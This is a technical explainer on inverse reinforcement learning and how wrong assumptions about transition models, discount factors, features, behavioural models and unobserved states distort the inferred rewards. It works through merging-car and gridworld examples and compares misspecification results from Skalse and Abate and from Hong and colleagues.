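# Inverse reinforcement learning with wrong prior knowledge and unobserved states

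## What inverse reinforcement learning needs to know beforehand

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, is called the *demonstrator* here and the "expert" in many papers. The *learner* is the algorithm or analyst that studies the demonstrator's behaviour. It outputs a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each state or action and that the demonstrator supposedly tried to maximise over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns high reward.

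Engineers want the inverse method because reward functions are hard to write. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, use the example of a self-driving car that has to merge into a congested motorway. A designer could add a point when the car's speed moves closer to that of the traffic and subtract one when it moves further away. This reward leaves out keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, and each omission means another round of tuning. However, recordings of real drivers on slip roads already exist. Early projects learned a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 measurable properties of flight, and the route preferences of taxi drivers. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published application is a Google Maps route model with 360 million parameters, fitted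 to 110 million trips.

A learner can't infer what a demonstrator wants from recordings alone. It also has to assume how the world responds to actions, how the demonstrator turns wants into choices, which properties of a situation could matter, and that the recordings contain what the demonstrator knew.

### The merging car as a decision process

The usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a *transition model* T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

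The numbers here for the merge are invented. A driver on the slip road is level with a car in the lane they want to enter. If the driver accelerates, they merge ahead of the other car at once with probability 0.8 and have a near miss with probability 0.2. If the driver brakes, they are certain to drop behind the other car and merge one step later. The reward is −1 for each step on the slip road, 10 for a merge and −20 for a near miss, and γ is 0.9. The process stops after a merge or a near miss.

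A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy, V(s), is the total discounted reward the policy earns on average from there on. The *Q-function* gives the same total for taking a particular action first:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states. Researchers write Q\* for the value of an action when the driver acts optimally afterwards. For accelerating, Q\* is −1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 3. Braking gives a reward of −1 now and −1 + 10 = 9 one step later, so its Q\* is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. An optimal policy therefore always brakes.

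### Working backwards

In the inverse problem, the learner knows everything in that description except the reward function. Instead, it has *trajectories*, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Arora and Doshi find the same loop in most methods. The learner guesses a reward function, solves the decision process to see what behaviour the guess would produce, compares that behaviour with the recordings, and changes the guess to reduce the difference. It repeats these steps until the two agree closely enough. Solving the decision process repeatedly takes the most computation.

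The learner's guess at the reward needs a form that the learner can adjust. The most common form is a *linear reward*, R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a), where each *feature* φ is a measurable property of the state or action and each w is its weight. In the merging car example, the features are a step on the slip road, a merge and a near miss, and their true weights are −1, 10 and −20. A policy's *feature counts* are the total amounts of each feature it produces on average, with later amounts discounted. Braking has counts of 1.9, 0.9 and 0, and accelerating has counts of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying each count by its weight and adding the results gives the policy's value again, which for braking is −1.9 + 9 = 7.1.

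This is why many methods try to match feature counts. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner whose policy has the same counts as the demonstrator's earns the same total under the true reward, even if it doesn't know the true weights. However, many policies and many sets of weights can produce the same counts.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses a principle from statistics to choose among the distributions over behaviour that match the observed feature counts. It picks the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the match. In the later "causal" version that Gleave and Toyer derive, the learner solves the decision process with a softened maximum. The value of a state becomes V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over actions, and the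 probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Better actions are more likely and no action is impossible, so an occasional bad choice in the data does not ruin the fit. Each update changes every weight in proportion to the observed feature count minus the predicted one.

Suppose 100 recorded drivers faced the merge. Of these, 90 braked and 10 accelerated, and two of those who accelerated had near misses. The learner starts with all weights at zero, so it predicts an even split between the two actions.

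| Feature count per driver | Observed | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on the slip road | 1.81 | 1.45 | +0.36 |
| Merges | 0.89 | 0.85 | +0.04 |
| Near misses | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.08 |

So the weight on near misses falls and the weight on merges rises, as they should. But the weight on time spent on the slip road also rises, and it changes faster than the other two. Repeating the update until the predicted counts match the observed ones gives weights of about 2.3 on time, 0.26 on merges and −0.51 on near misses. These weights predict that 90 in 100 drivers brake, which matches the data, but they also imply that drivers like spending time on the slip road.

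Bayesian methods keep the whole range of candidate explanations. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir start from a *prior*, a probability for each possible reward function before any data, and revise it with every observed action. To do this, they need the probability of the action under each candidate reward function. They use the Boltzmann likelihood, in which the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(α Q\*(s, a)), where α expresses confidence in the demonstrator's ability to pick good actions. With the true weights and α = 1, a merging driver brakes with probability 98%. This falls to 60% at α = 0.1 and 50% at α = 0. Multiplying the prior by the likelihoods of all observed actions gives, up to a constant, the revised probability of each reward function.

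### Several rewards, one behaviour

The learner that concluded drivers like slip roads had made no false assumption. Its transition model, discount factor and features were all correct, and drivers with the true weights and an α of about 0.54 would brake 90% of the time. Several reward functions fit the same behaviour, and the data were not enough to choose between them. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is then equally good. More plausible rewards can also fit the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir draw a four-state process in which the demonstrator keeps returning to one state. That state may be rewarding, or one of the two states that tend to follow it may be. Some differences between rewards are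 harmless. Gleave and Toyer point out that multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes the best policy, and neither does "potential shaping", which adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. Other differences do change the best policy, though sometimes only in states the demonstrator never visited. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not single out the reward, but they show that it can help to observe behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

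Arora and Doshi describe a measure of how wrong a learned reward is, the *inverse learning error*. The learner computes the best policy for the learned reward, and the error is the difference in value between that policy and the demonstrator's, both measured under the *true* reward. Ramachandran and Amir use a similar measure, policy loss, which takes the best possible policy as the standard instead of the demonstrator's. Comparing the learned and true rewards number by number is a poor test, because rewards that look different can lead to the same behaviour, and a small difference in reward can change the behaviour. Counting the states in which the learner's policy departs from the demonstrator's is not much better, since one bad action in a crucial state can ruin the task. Arora and Doshi caution that no single measure gives a complete evaluation.

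By that measure, the slip-road reward has no error at first, because its best policy is to brake, which earns the full 7.1 under the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on the fact that a wrong reward can still produce a good policy. Their algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's reward, but it ends with a policy that performs close to the demonstrator's under that reward. The error changes if the car has a third option, to stay level with the other car for another step. Each step of waiting earns 2.3 under the learned weights, so the best policy is to wait for ever. That policy is worth −10 under the true reward, and the loss rises to 17.1. The inverse learning error therefore depends on the environment as well as the learned reward. Calculating it also requires the true reward, so it can be used only in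 tests where the experimenter wrote that reward.

### What the learner takes as given

Russell's original 1998 statement of the problem, which Ramachandran and Amir reproduce, already requires measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Later methods spelled out the other requirements, and the merging car example shows how much depends on each one.

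The learner first needs a transition model. Suppose it took its model from quieter traffic, where accelerating always succeeds. Under the true weights, accelerating would then be worth 9 and braking still only 7.1, so the 90 drivers who brake would seem to be choosing the worse action. Changing the weight on near misses can't explain their choice, because near misses never happen in the learner's model. The learner can therefore explain the braking only by wrongly concluding that drivers like being on the slip road or dislike merging.

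The discount factor also affects which weights the learner infers, though less obviously. The reward for braking comes a step later, so braking's value depends on how much a delayed reward counts. With the same three weights, accelerating is the better choice when γ is below 4/9. A learner that assumed such a γ would have to find other weights to explain all the braking.

Inverse reinforcement learning also needs a list of features. If the designer leaves out near misses, the learner can still explain the braking, either by a liking for the slip road or by the slightly better odds of merging. If the learner is also built to assume that time on the slip road carries a penalty, only the odds of merging remain, and the result is that drivers appear to value a merge at more than nine times the penalty for a step, so their caution is mistaken for patience. Even a complete list can mislead through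 its units. Arora and Doshi report that Neu and Szepesvári proved that accuracy depends closely on how the designer scales the correct features. In the example, counting slip-road time in tens of steps, with nothing else changed, makes the same update settle on weights equivalent to 0.34 per step, 3.8 per merge and −7.6 per near miss. The fit to the data is identical, but these weights imply that the drivers mostly want to avoid collisions.

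The *behavioural model*, the assumption about how a reward turns into a policy, is harder to check. Ramachandran and Amir require that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward rather than explore, and that its policy stays the same over time. Two reasonable models can also assign different probabilities to the same routes. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes between two points, where two of the routes share their first turn. Their maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann choice at each junction gives 50% to the route with its own first turn and 25% to each of the others. A learner that used the wrong model would infer a preference where the demonstrator had none.

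The 2008 formula has a weakness when outcomes are uncertain. It assigns higher probability to trajectories that collect more reward, even when the extra reward comes from luck. Gleave and Toyer show that this makes the model of the demonstrator risk-seeking, as though the demonstrator could choose to be lucky. The causal version avoids this by making each action depend only on what the demonstrator could have known at the time.

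Bayesian methods also require a prior over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the reward, a bell-shaped or sharply peaked one where most states should have negligible reward, and one with humps at both extremes for tasks with a few goal states. A prior that ruled out any preference for slip roads would have prevented the inference that merging drivers like them, but it would also have been an assumption that might be false for another population. Methods without an explicit prior still make such assumptions. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm, given a complete optimal policy, returns the most probable reward under the sharply peaked prior.

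### Three ways to miss a state

The last input is the recording. In the standard definition, the learner sees every state and action of every trajectory, and the demonstrator knew which state it was in. Real data violate these assumptions in three ways, which need different remedies.

Part of a demonstration may be hidden from the learner, a problem called *occlusion*. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the earlier version of Arora and Doshi's article, describes a merging car whose sensors detect a neighbouring car late or lose it behind other vehicles. The demonstrator knew the state throughout, but the learner's recording has gaps. If a parked lorry hides mostly the drivers who brake, discarding the incomplete recordings skews the feature counts towards those who accelerate. Algorithms for hidden data, which Doshi and others developed on patrolling robots, try to fill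 the gaps instead.

Sometimes the demonstrator cannot observe the full state. A driver with a car in the blind spot acts on a guess about whether the lane is free, so the situation should be described as a *belief state*, the probabilities the driver assigns to the possible true states. A learner that uses complete footage from an overhead camera wrongly infers that the driver is indifferent to collisions when he accelerates beside the other car, because the footage shows a car he could not see.

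In the opposite case, *hidden context*, the demonstrator acted on knowledge that no recording contains. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, give the example of a person who walks around an obstacle that a robot cannot perceive. The robot learns the detour and makes it even when the way is clear. On the slip road, the ten drivers who accelerated may have seen the traffic ahead open up, in which case accelerating was safe and right. If the data record only that they were level with the other car, the learner treats the ten as mistakes and infers a weaker aversion to near misses than any of the hundred drivers had. Nothing in the data shows where this information is missing, whereas a lorry that blocks the view leaves a visible gap.

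Economists start by assuming that the decision maker sees part of the state that the researcher does not. Rawat and Rust observe that an optimal policy in a Markov decision process almost always picks a single action in each state, whereas people in the same recorded state take different actions. Econometric models attribute this variation to the part of the state that only the decision maker sees, while maximum entropy methods can attribute it to random error. Under standard assumptions, both lead to the same formula for the probability of an action, so we cannot tell from a good fit which explanation is correct.

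### How the survey sorts the difficulties

Arora and Doshi list four main challenges: ambiguity, generalisation to states that the demonstrations never reached, sensitivity to the correctness of prior knowledge, and computation that grows disproportionately with the size of the problem. They count the features and the transition model as prior knowledge. They say the learner's designer must either get these right, which is often difficult in practice, or find methods that depend on them less or learn them from data. The 2018 version treats imperfect observation as an extension, not as one of the four challenges, and revises the problem definition to allow for missing or wrong state-action pairs.

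It makes sense to treat this problem separately, because the usual remedies for the others do not solve it. More recordings improve generalisation and faster solvers reduce computing time, but neither corrects a learner whose model treats accelerating as always safe. Recordings of another thousand drivers braking would only strengthen its inference that people like slip roads. Progress has been clearest on computation. In 2018 Arora and Doshi criticised existing methods for not scaling reasonably beyond a few dozen states. Even then, this understated what was possible on problems with a convenient structure, since the taxi model of Ziebart and colleagues had over 300,000 road segments as states. The Google Maps work has since gone much further. Arora and Doshi also listed as a shortcoming that people still had to set features, priors and confidence parameters by hand. Methods still have to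 assume a behavioural model, too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) starts from the point that every method needs such a model and that real human behaviour is too complex to fit it exactly. This leaves open how large an error a method can tolerate before the reward it infers goes badly wrong.

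## A slightly wrong discount factor or transition model

Nobody knows a demonstrator's discount factor exactly. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, and in machine learning the designer often picks the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Transition models are also approximations, so it matters whether a small error in either leads to only a small error in the inferred reward.

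Two papers give results that seem at first to contradict each other. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, for the standard behavioural models, even the slightest error rules out any useful guarantee. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that the error in the reward shrinks along with the error in the model under certain conditions, which account for most of the disagreement.

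### Two routes, two discount factors

Skalse and Abate use a three-state example to explain the problem. An agent starts in s₀ and finishes in s₂, going either directly or through s₁. Their example doesn't assign specific values to the rewards, so the numbers here are only one possible choice.

| | Direct route | Detour, first leg | Detour, second leg | Detour's value at γ = 0.90 | Detour's value at γ = 0.95 |
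|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered reward | 1 | −90 | +100 | 0 | 5 |

With a discount factor of 0.90, the altered detour is worth −90 + 0.90 × 100 = 0, the same as the plain detour. An optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent with this discount factor behaves identically under the two rewards, so no number of recordings will be enough to tell which one it has. At 0.95, the altered detour is worth 5, more than the direct route.

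The alteration takes 90 units of reward from the agent on the detour and gives back 100 one step later. At a discount factor of 0.90 these amounts cancel, so the detour's value doesn't change. The alteration raises that value for an agent with a higher discount factor and lowers it for an agent with a lower one.

Suppose that the demonstrator discounts at 0.90, that the altered reward is its true one, and that the learner assumes 0.95. The demonstrator favours the direct route. The plain reward fits that behaviour, so the learner may well return it. Planning with the plain reward at 0.95 then selects the direct route, although the detour is better under the true reward at 0.95. The learner can also fail when judged at the demonstrator's own 0.90. The plain reward picks the right route there, but the learner could just as well have returned a reward that makes the detour a fair loan at 0.95,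 with +95 on the first leg and −100 on the second. At 0.90 that detour is worth 5, so the learned reward again favours the wrong route.

When the two discount factors are closer together, the loan must be larger to change the choice. With discount factors of 0.900 and 0.901, a payment of −1,800 followed one step later by +2,000 is worth 0 under the first and 2 under the second, which is still enough to flip the choice.

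The loan is a case of *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward of every transition to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ(s₁) is −100 and Φ is zero elsewhere. Gleave and Toyer point out that shaping never changes the best policy, but this holds only when the agent's discount factor equals the γ in the formula.

### Slippery ground and firm ground

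A wrong transition model causes the same kind of problem. Skalse and Abate describe a square grid whose edges wrap around, so an agent leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. The agent can try to go up, down, left or right. It always succeeds on firm ground. On slippery ground, an attempt to go right moves it right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work the same way. Rewards depend on how the agent actually moves. The following two rewards fit their description.

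| Movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On slippery ground, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1 under the second. Trying to go left earns −1 under both rewards, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so the two rewards are indistinguishable there. On firm ground the agent never moves diagonally, and it gets a positive reward for going right under the first reward and for going left under the second.

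Suppose the demonstrator lives on slippery ground with the second reward, and the learner assumes firm ground. The demonstrator mostly heads right, so the learner concludes that moving straight right is good. Under the true reward, the demonstrator loses a point on each such move and accepts the loss for the sake of the diagonal moves. A robot that follows the learned reward on firm ground will lose a point at every step. The learned reward is also unsafe on slippery ground, because diagonal moves never occur in the learner's model and it can assign them any value. If it assigns −2 to a diagonal move to the right, an attempt to go right is worth −1 on average, and the robot avoids the direction the demonstrator preferred.

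Skalse and Abate call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same:

Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′)

The sum is over next states, and τ is the transition model. The average stays the same only for that τ. If an action's reward is 50 or −50 with equal probability, its average reward is 0. If the probabilities are instead 51% and 49%, the average is 1, and larger rewards would make it as large as we like. The two transition models need to differ for only one action in one state, because the rewards for that action can be large enough to dominate all the others.

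### How far apart two rewards are

The loan and the grid both produce pairs of rewards that are equivalent in one setting and opposed in another. To turn this into a theorem, Skalse and Abate needed a measure of the difference. They start from the *policy ordering*, which ranks all possible policies by the total discounted reward they earn on average. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they proved that two rewards give the same ordering exactly when some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant turns one into the other. The shaping must use the environment's discount factor, and the redistribution must use its transition model.

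Euclidean distance ignores this. A tiny reward and its negative are close together, yet they rank every pair of policies in opposite order. Skalse et al. therefore devised the *STARC distance* in 2023. They replace each reward with the smallest one, measured by the sum of its squares, that shaping and redistribution can produce from it. They then divide each of these by its length, so that scale no longer matters. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

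The distance ranges from 0, for identical orderings, to 1, for exactly opposite ones. Most pairs of rewards are close to 0.5 apart. In the three-state example there is only one real decision, so two rewards that each favour a route must be either 0 or 1 apart. The plain and altered rewards are 0 apart at a discount factor of 0.90 and 1 apart at 0.95. The two grid rewards are 0 apart on slippery ground and 1 apart on firm ground.

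Skalse and Abate justify this measure by showing that it bounds the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another that the learned reward ranks at least as high. The loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance, and for some such switch it is at least a smaller constant times that distance. Any other measure that gives both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC, the most widely used alternative when they wrote, gives neither bound, and it can assign nearly its maximum distance to two equivalent rewards that differ only by redistribution.

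### What the theorems rule out

Skalse and Abate suppose that the demonstrator follows one behavioural model, g, while the learner assumes another, f. With unlimited data, the learner sees the policy g(R\*) that the true reward R\* produces, and returns some reward that would produce the same policy under f. They call f *ε-robust* to g if, whatever the true reward is, every reward that the learner could return lies within ε of it. The definition also requires that the learner stay within ε when its assumption is correct, and that f be able to produce every policy that g can.

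In 2023, Skalse and Abate asked only whether the learner recovers exactly the right ordering of policies, or at least the right set of best policies. A wrong discount factor or transition model ruled out both, but they expected a nearly correct one to give a nearly correct reward, and left the matter for later work. The 2024 theorems show that it need not. If potential shaping doesn't affect a behavioural model, and actions make any difference to what happens next, then any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee with ε below 0.5. The same holds for the transition model if redistribution doesn't affect the behavioural model. Neither potential shaping nor redistribution affects the optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy models, and the same should be true of most models that anyone is likely to propose.

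A guarantee of 0.5 is of very little use, because a learner could return a reward of zero everywhere without looking at the recordings, and that reward is exactly 0.5 away from every reward that ranks some policies above others.

The 0.5 comes from the case where the demonstrator discounts at 0.90 and we judge the result at 0.95. The plain and altered rewards lead to identical recordings, so the learner returns the same answer for both. At 0.95 those two rewards are a distance of 1 apart, so no single answer can be closer than 0.5 to both. If we judge at 0.90 instead, the ambiguity comes from the learner's assumed discount factor of 0.95. Some rewards that are equivalent at 0.95 are opposites at 0.90, and the data can't stop the learner from returning the wrong one.

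By contrast, a wrong temperature (the α of the Boltzmann model) does no harm on its own. If merging drivers have an α of 0.54 and the learner assumes 1, the learner can still reproduce their behaviour by multiplying all the true weights by 0.54. That changes no ranking, so the STARC distance is zero. A wrong entropy weight in the causal entropy model is harmless for the same reason.

Skalse and Abate also show that the Boltzmann and causal entropy models tolerate exactly those errors that make a demonstrator look like another demonstrator of the assumed kind whose reward is within ε of the original. The Boltzmann model tolerates much more if the learner only needs the right set of best policies. Skalse and Abate proved that the demonstrator then only has to take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A driver who picks the best action 90% of the time and otherwise chooses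 at random would qualify. The assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no error by either of the 2023 standards.

### Almost the same behaviour, opposite rewards

Even with the right discount factor and transition model, the learner may see a policy slightly different from the one it expects, because the demonstrator may have small quirks and a finite set of recordings never shows the policy's exact probabilities. Skalse and Abate therefore also asked whether nearly identical policies always come from similar rewards. They found that in any behavioural model where policies change smoothly with rewards, nearly identical policies can come from rewards that are any STARC distance below 1 apart.

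In the simplest case, the rewards are tiny. If we divide the true weights of the merging drivers by 1,000, the advantage of braking falls from 4.1 to 0.0041, and a Boltzmann-rational driver with α = 1 brakes 50.1% of the time. If we also reverse all the signs, the driver brakes 49.9% of the time. These two drivers want opposite things, but we could not tell them apart from a thousand recordings.

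As Skalse and Abate note in their long 2024 article, people are unlikely to have rewards so close to zero, and learning algorithms are unlikely to propose them. But setting a minimum size for rewards does not solve the problem, because a reward can be large only because it contains a large loan, while the preference between routes is tiny. For example, at γ = 0.90, a detour that pays −90 and then +100 is worth 0. If the direct route pays 0.001 in one reward and −0.001 in the other, both rewards are large and almost equal, yet they favour different routes. To exclude the pair, the learner would have to set a minimum size for what remains of a reward after the loan is removed.

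### A bound under stronger conditions

Hong and colleagues instead describe the reward by a list of unknown parameters θ, such as the weights of a linear reward. The learner picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under its assumed model, and the error in the reward is the squared Euclidean distance between this estimate and the true θ. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed policy. This is the average log ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to the demonstrator's actions, and it is zero when the policies agree.

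Their first theorem is also negative. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recordings, there is a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one under every reward and in every state, yet the squared error exceeds half of its largest possible value. This does not require unlikely recordings, since every recorded action is the demonstrator's most probable one.

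Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice of a number between 0 and 1. When θ is near 1 the reward favours high numbers, and when θ is near 0 it favours low ones. The learner sees the demonstrator choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but the demonstrator has a quirk that, when θ is below 0.001, makes it give a billion times too much weight to a tiny interval around the recorded choice. The interval can be as narrow as we like, so the quirk hardly changes the policy as a whole. Hong and colleagues don't expect to meet such people. The quirk has to fall exactly on the actions that happened to be recorded and leave the choices right next to them improbable.

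Their second theorem excludes demonstrators like this by assuming *strong log-concavity*. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with some fixed curvature c. In particular, once an action has started to become less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate should never make them switch to vanilla. When both the true and the assumed policies satisfy the condition,

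average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where the divergence is now an average over the states that the demonstrator visits, under the true reward. The bound is linear in the *squared* error, so cutting the divergence to a hundredth cuts the bound on the error itself only to a tenth.

Suppose that, in the example of the merging drivers, the learner is given a reward of −1 for each step on the slip road and 10 for a merge, and only has to find the weight on near misses, which lies between −20 and 0. The true weight is −20, and the learner's Boltzmann model with α = 1 predicts that drivers with this weight brake 98.4% of the time. If they actually brake 97% of the time, the divergence is 0.0047 and c is about 0.00064, so the error in the weight is at most 3.8. The learner would infer a weight of about −16.9, an error of 3.1. Even a discrepancy of 1.4 percentage points matters here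 because c is small. Drivers who nearly always brake hardly change their behaviour when the weight changes, so their behaviour reveals little about it.

Hong and colleagues then bound the divergence for two errors, in an environment with |A| actions and rewards no larger than R_max. If the demonstrator believes in a transition model whose next-state probabilities differ from the learner's by at most Δ in total for any action, the divergence is at most 2|A|R_max Δ / (1 − γ)². If the demonstrator discounts at γ₁ while the learner assumes γ₂, it is at most 2|A|R_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)). Both bounds shrink to zero with the mismatch, but they can be very loose. With the altered reward from the three-state example, a demonstrator who discounts at 0.95 and a learner who assumes 0.90, the second bound is 4,000, while the actual divergence for a Boltzmann-rational choice between the two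 routes is about 1.2.

### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

The theory could not determine how real errors behave, so Hong and colleagues ran experiments, starting with three gridworlds of 8 by 4 cells. The goal gives a reward of 3. A waypoint traps the agent and gives a reward of 1, while lava traps it and gives no reward. 30% of moves go in an unintended direction, and the true discount factor is 0.98. The learner is given everything except the goal's reward, for which it tries 64 values between 1 and 4. The researchers calculated exactly how often each demonstrator visits each state, so there was no sampling noise.

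One group of simulated demonstrators underestimated how often moves go astray. They headed for the goal past the lava even where the waypoint was closer and safer to reach. Another group was short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. A learner that accounts for neither bias can explain the first group's behavior only by overestimating the reward for the goal, and the second group's only by underestimating it. On all three maps, small divergences gave small errors in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

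The second environment was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, with 32 candidate values between 0 and 1. Each estimate used 10,000 observations, and the researchers repeated it on ten independent samples. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged how much sideways acceleration a unit of power produces, and others had not finished learning the game. The pattern was the same as in the gridworlds.

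Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them and treated it as the true demonstrator. The learner's model was a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal one. The error in the inferred position shrank as the human policy's share grew, and there was no sign that a slightly wrong model could give a terrible estimate.

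These results are encouraging, but the tests were easier because each had only one unknown number. A learner that can only adjust the goal's reward or the position of the pad cannot add a loan or move reward between the outcomes of an action. The human experiment also ends with a learner whose model is the demonstrator's own policy, so the error had to be small at that end. The experiment is useful evidence mainly because the error did not become large before that point.

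### Why the two results differ

Strong log-concavity excludes Skalse and Abate's examples. The demonstrator's behaviour does not change along a fair loan, so the log-probability curve is flat and no positive c exists. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one θ best fits the demonstrator's behaviour, and they treat ambiguity as a separate issue from misspecification. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have more than one best-fitting reward. Their theorems show that the two issues are hard to separate, because ambiguity that is harmless under the correct discount factor becomes harmful under a slightly different one.

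They also call strong log-concavity opaque, and complain that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds. It can fail in very small problems. Hong and colleagues themselves give a nine-cell grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between, so seeing someone go up supports two separate ranges of θ. They warn that relying on the bound when the condition fails could give a user a catastrophically bad reward without the user noticing.

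The learner's freedom in choosing a reward matters more than either condition alone. Skalse and Abate give an extreme case: if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best, so an error in it may do no harm. Weaker restrictions can also help, but requiring each weight to have a sensible sign is not enough. When the probability of a near miss is 20%, the merging drivers prefer braking by 4.1. Weights of −91 per step, 300 per merge and −280 per near miss have sensible signs and give exactly the same preference. If the probability is 19%, the true weights still favour braking, by 3.8, but the larger weights favour accelerating by 1.7. Limiting every weight to at most 20 in size would prevent this reversal, because a change of one percentage point could then shift the preference by at most 0.4.

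Such a limit works only if the learner knows the temperature. Weights of −4.55, 15 and −14 obey the limit, and with an α of 20 they produce the same behaviour as the large weights. So a free temperature, which is harmless when everything else is correct, makes the limit on large opposing rewards ineffective. The true reward must also satisfy the limit, which the learner can't check from behaviour alone.

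How serious the error looks also depends on the distance used to measure it. Suppose no reward in the three-state example exceeds 100 in size, and the two discount factors are 0.900 and 0.901. A loan of −90 and +100 is then worth at most 0.1, so it can flip the choice only if the direct route is worth less than that. If the direct route gives a reward of 0.05, the STARC distance between the plain and altered rewards at 0.901 is the maximum of 1, although taking the wrong route loses only 0.05. The distance is this large because STARC compares the loss with the gap between the best and worst policies, which is also 0.05 here. Whether this counts as a disaster depends on whether 0.05 is a lot to the person concerned, which we can't infer from their behaviour.

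Hong and colleagues' parameter distance has the opposite weakness, since two rewards can be close in θ and still rank policies differently. They chose it because people often want to use an inferred reward in an environment nobody has specified yet, and there will always be some environment where a small difference between rewards leads to much worse performance. Skalse and Abate agree, and prove that the standard models can't guarantee a good result under a different transition model or discount factor even when the learner has the original ones right.

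Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that hold for every possible reward, so a single bad pair is enough to break one. Bad pairs may be rare. Suppose the direct route and the two legs of the detour have rewards drawn independently from the same bell curve around zero. The demonstrator discounts at 0.90, while the learner assumes 0.95 and returns the smallest reward that fits. This reward always picks the right route when judged at 0.90, but picks the wrong one in about 0.8% of cases when judged at 0.95. Real rewards are not random draws, though, and many human projects involve a loss now and a larger gain later, the pattern that makes the discount factor matter. Skalse and Abate sketch a probabilistic version of their framework in which the learner considers only a set of likely rewards, but this still requires someone to specify which rewards are likely.

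The results of Hong and colleagues are more relevant to a designer who has a few well-understood features and knows roughly how large their weights can be. For that designer, a more accurate model should be worth the effort. Skalse and Abate's results are more relevant to someone who fits a flexible reward, with a separate number for every transition. They recommend examining such rewards carefully before use, adding other kinds of data, and developing algorithms that tolerate errors. They cite one such algorithm, which tolerates errors in the transition model.

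### Judging a reward by its use

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the loss in the task the reward will be used for, instead of searching for one correct distance. The task might be planning in a new environment, imitating a policy or estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. The learner keeps all the rewards that fit the evidence and chooses the option whose worst loss over that set is smallest. If even this loss is too large, the evidence is not good enough for the task.

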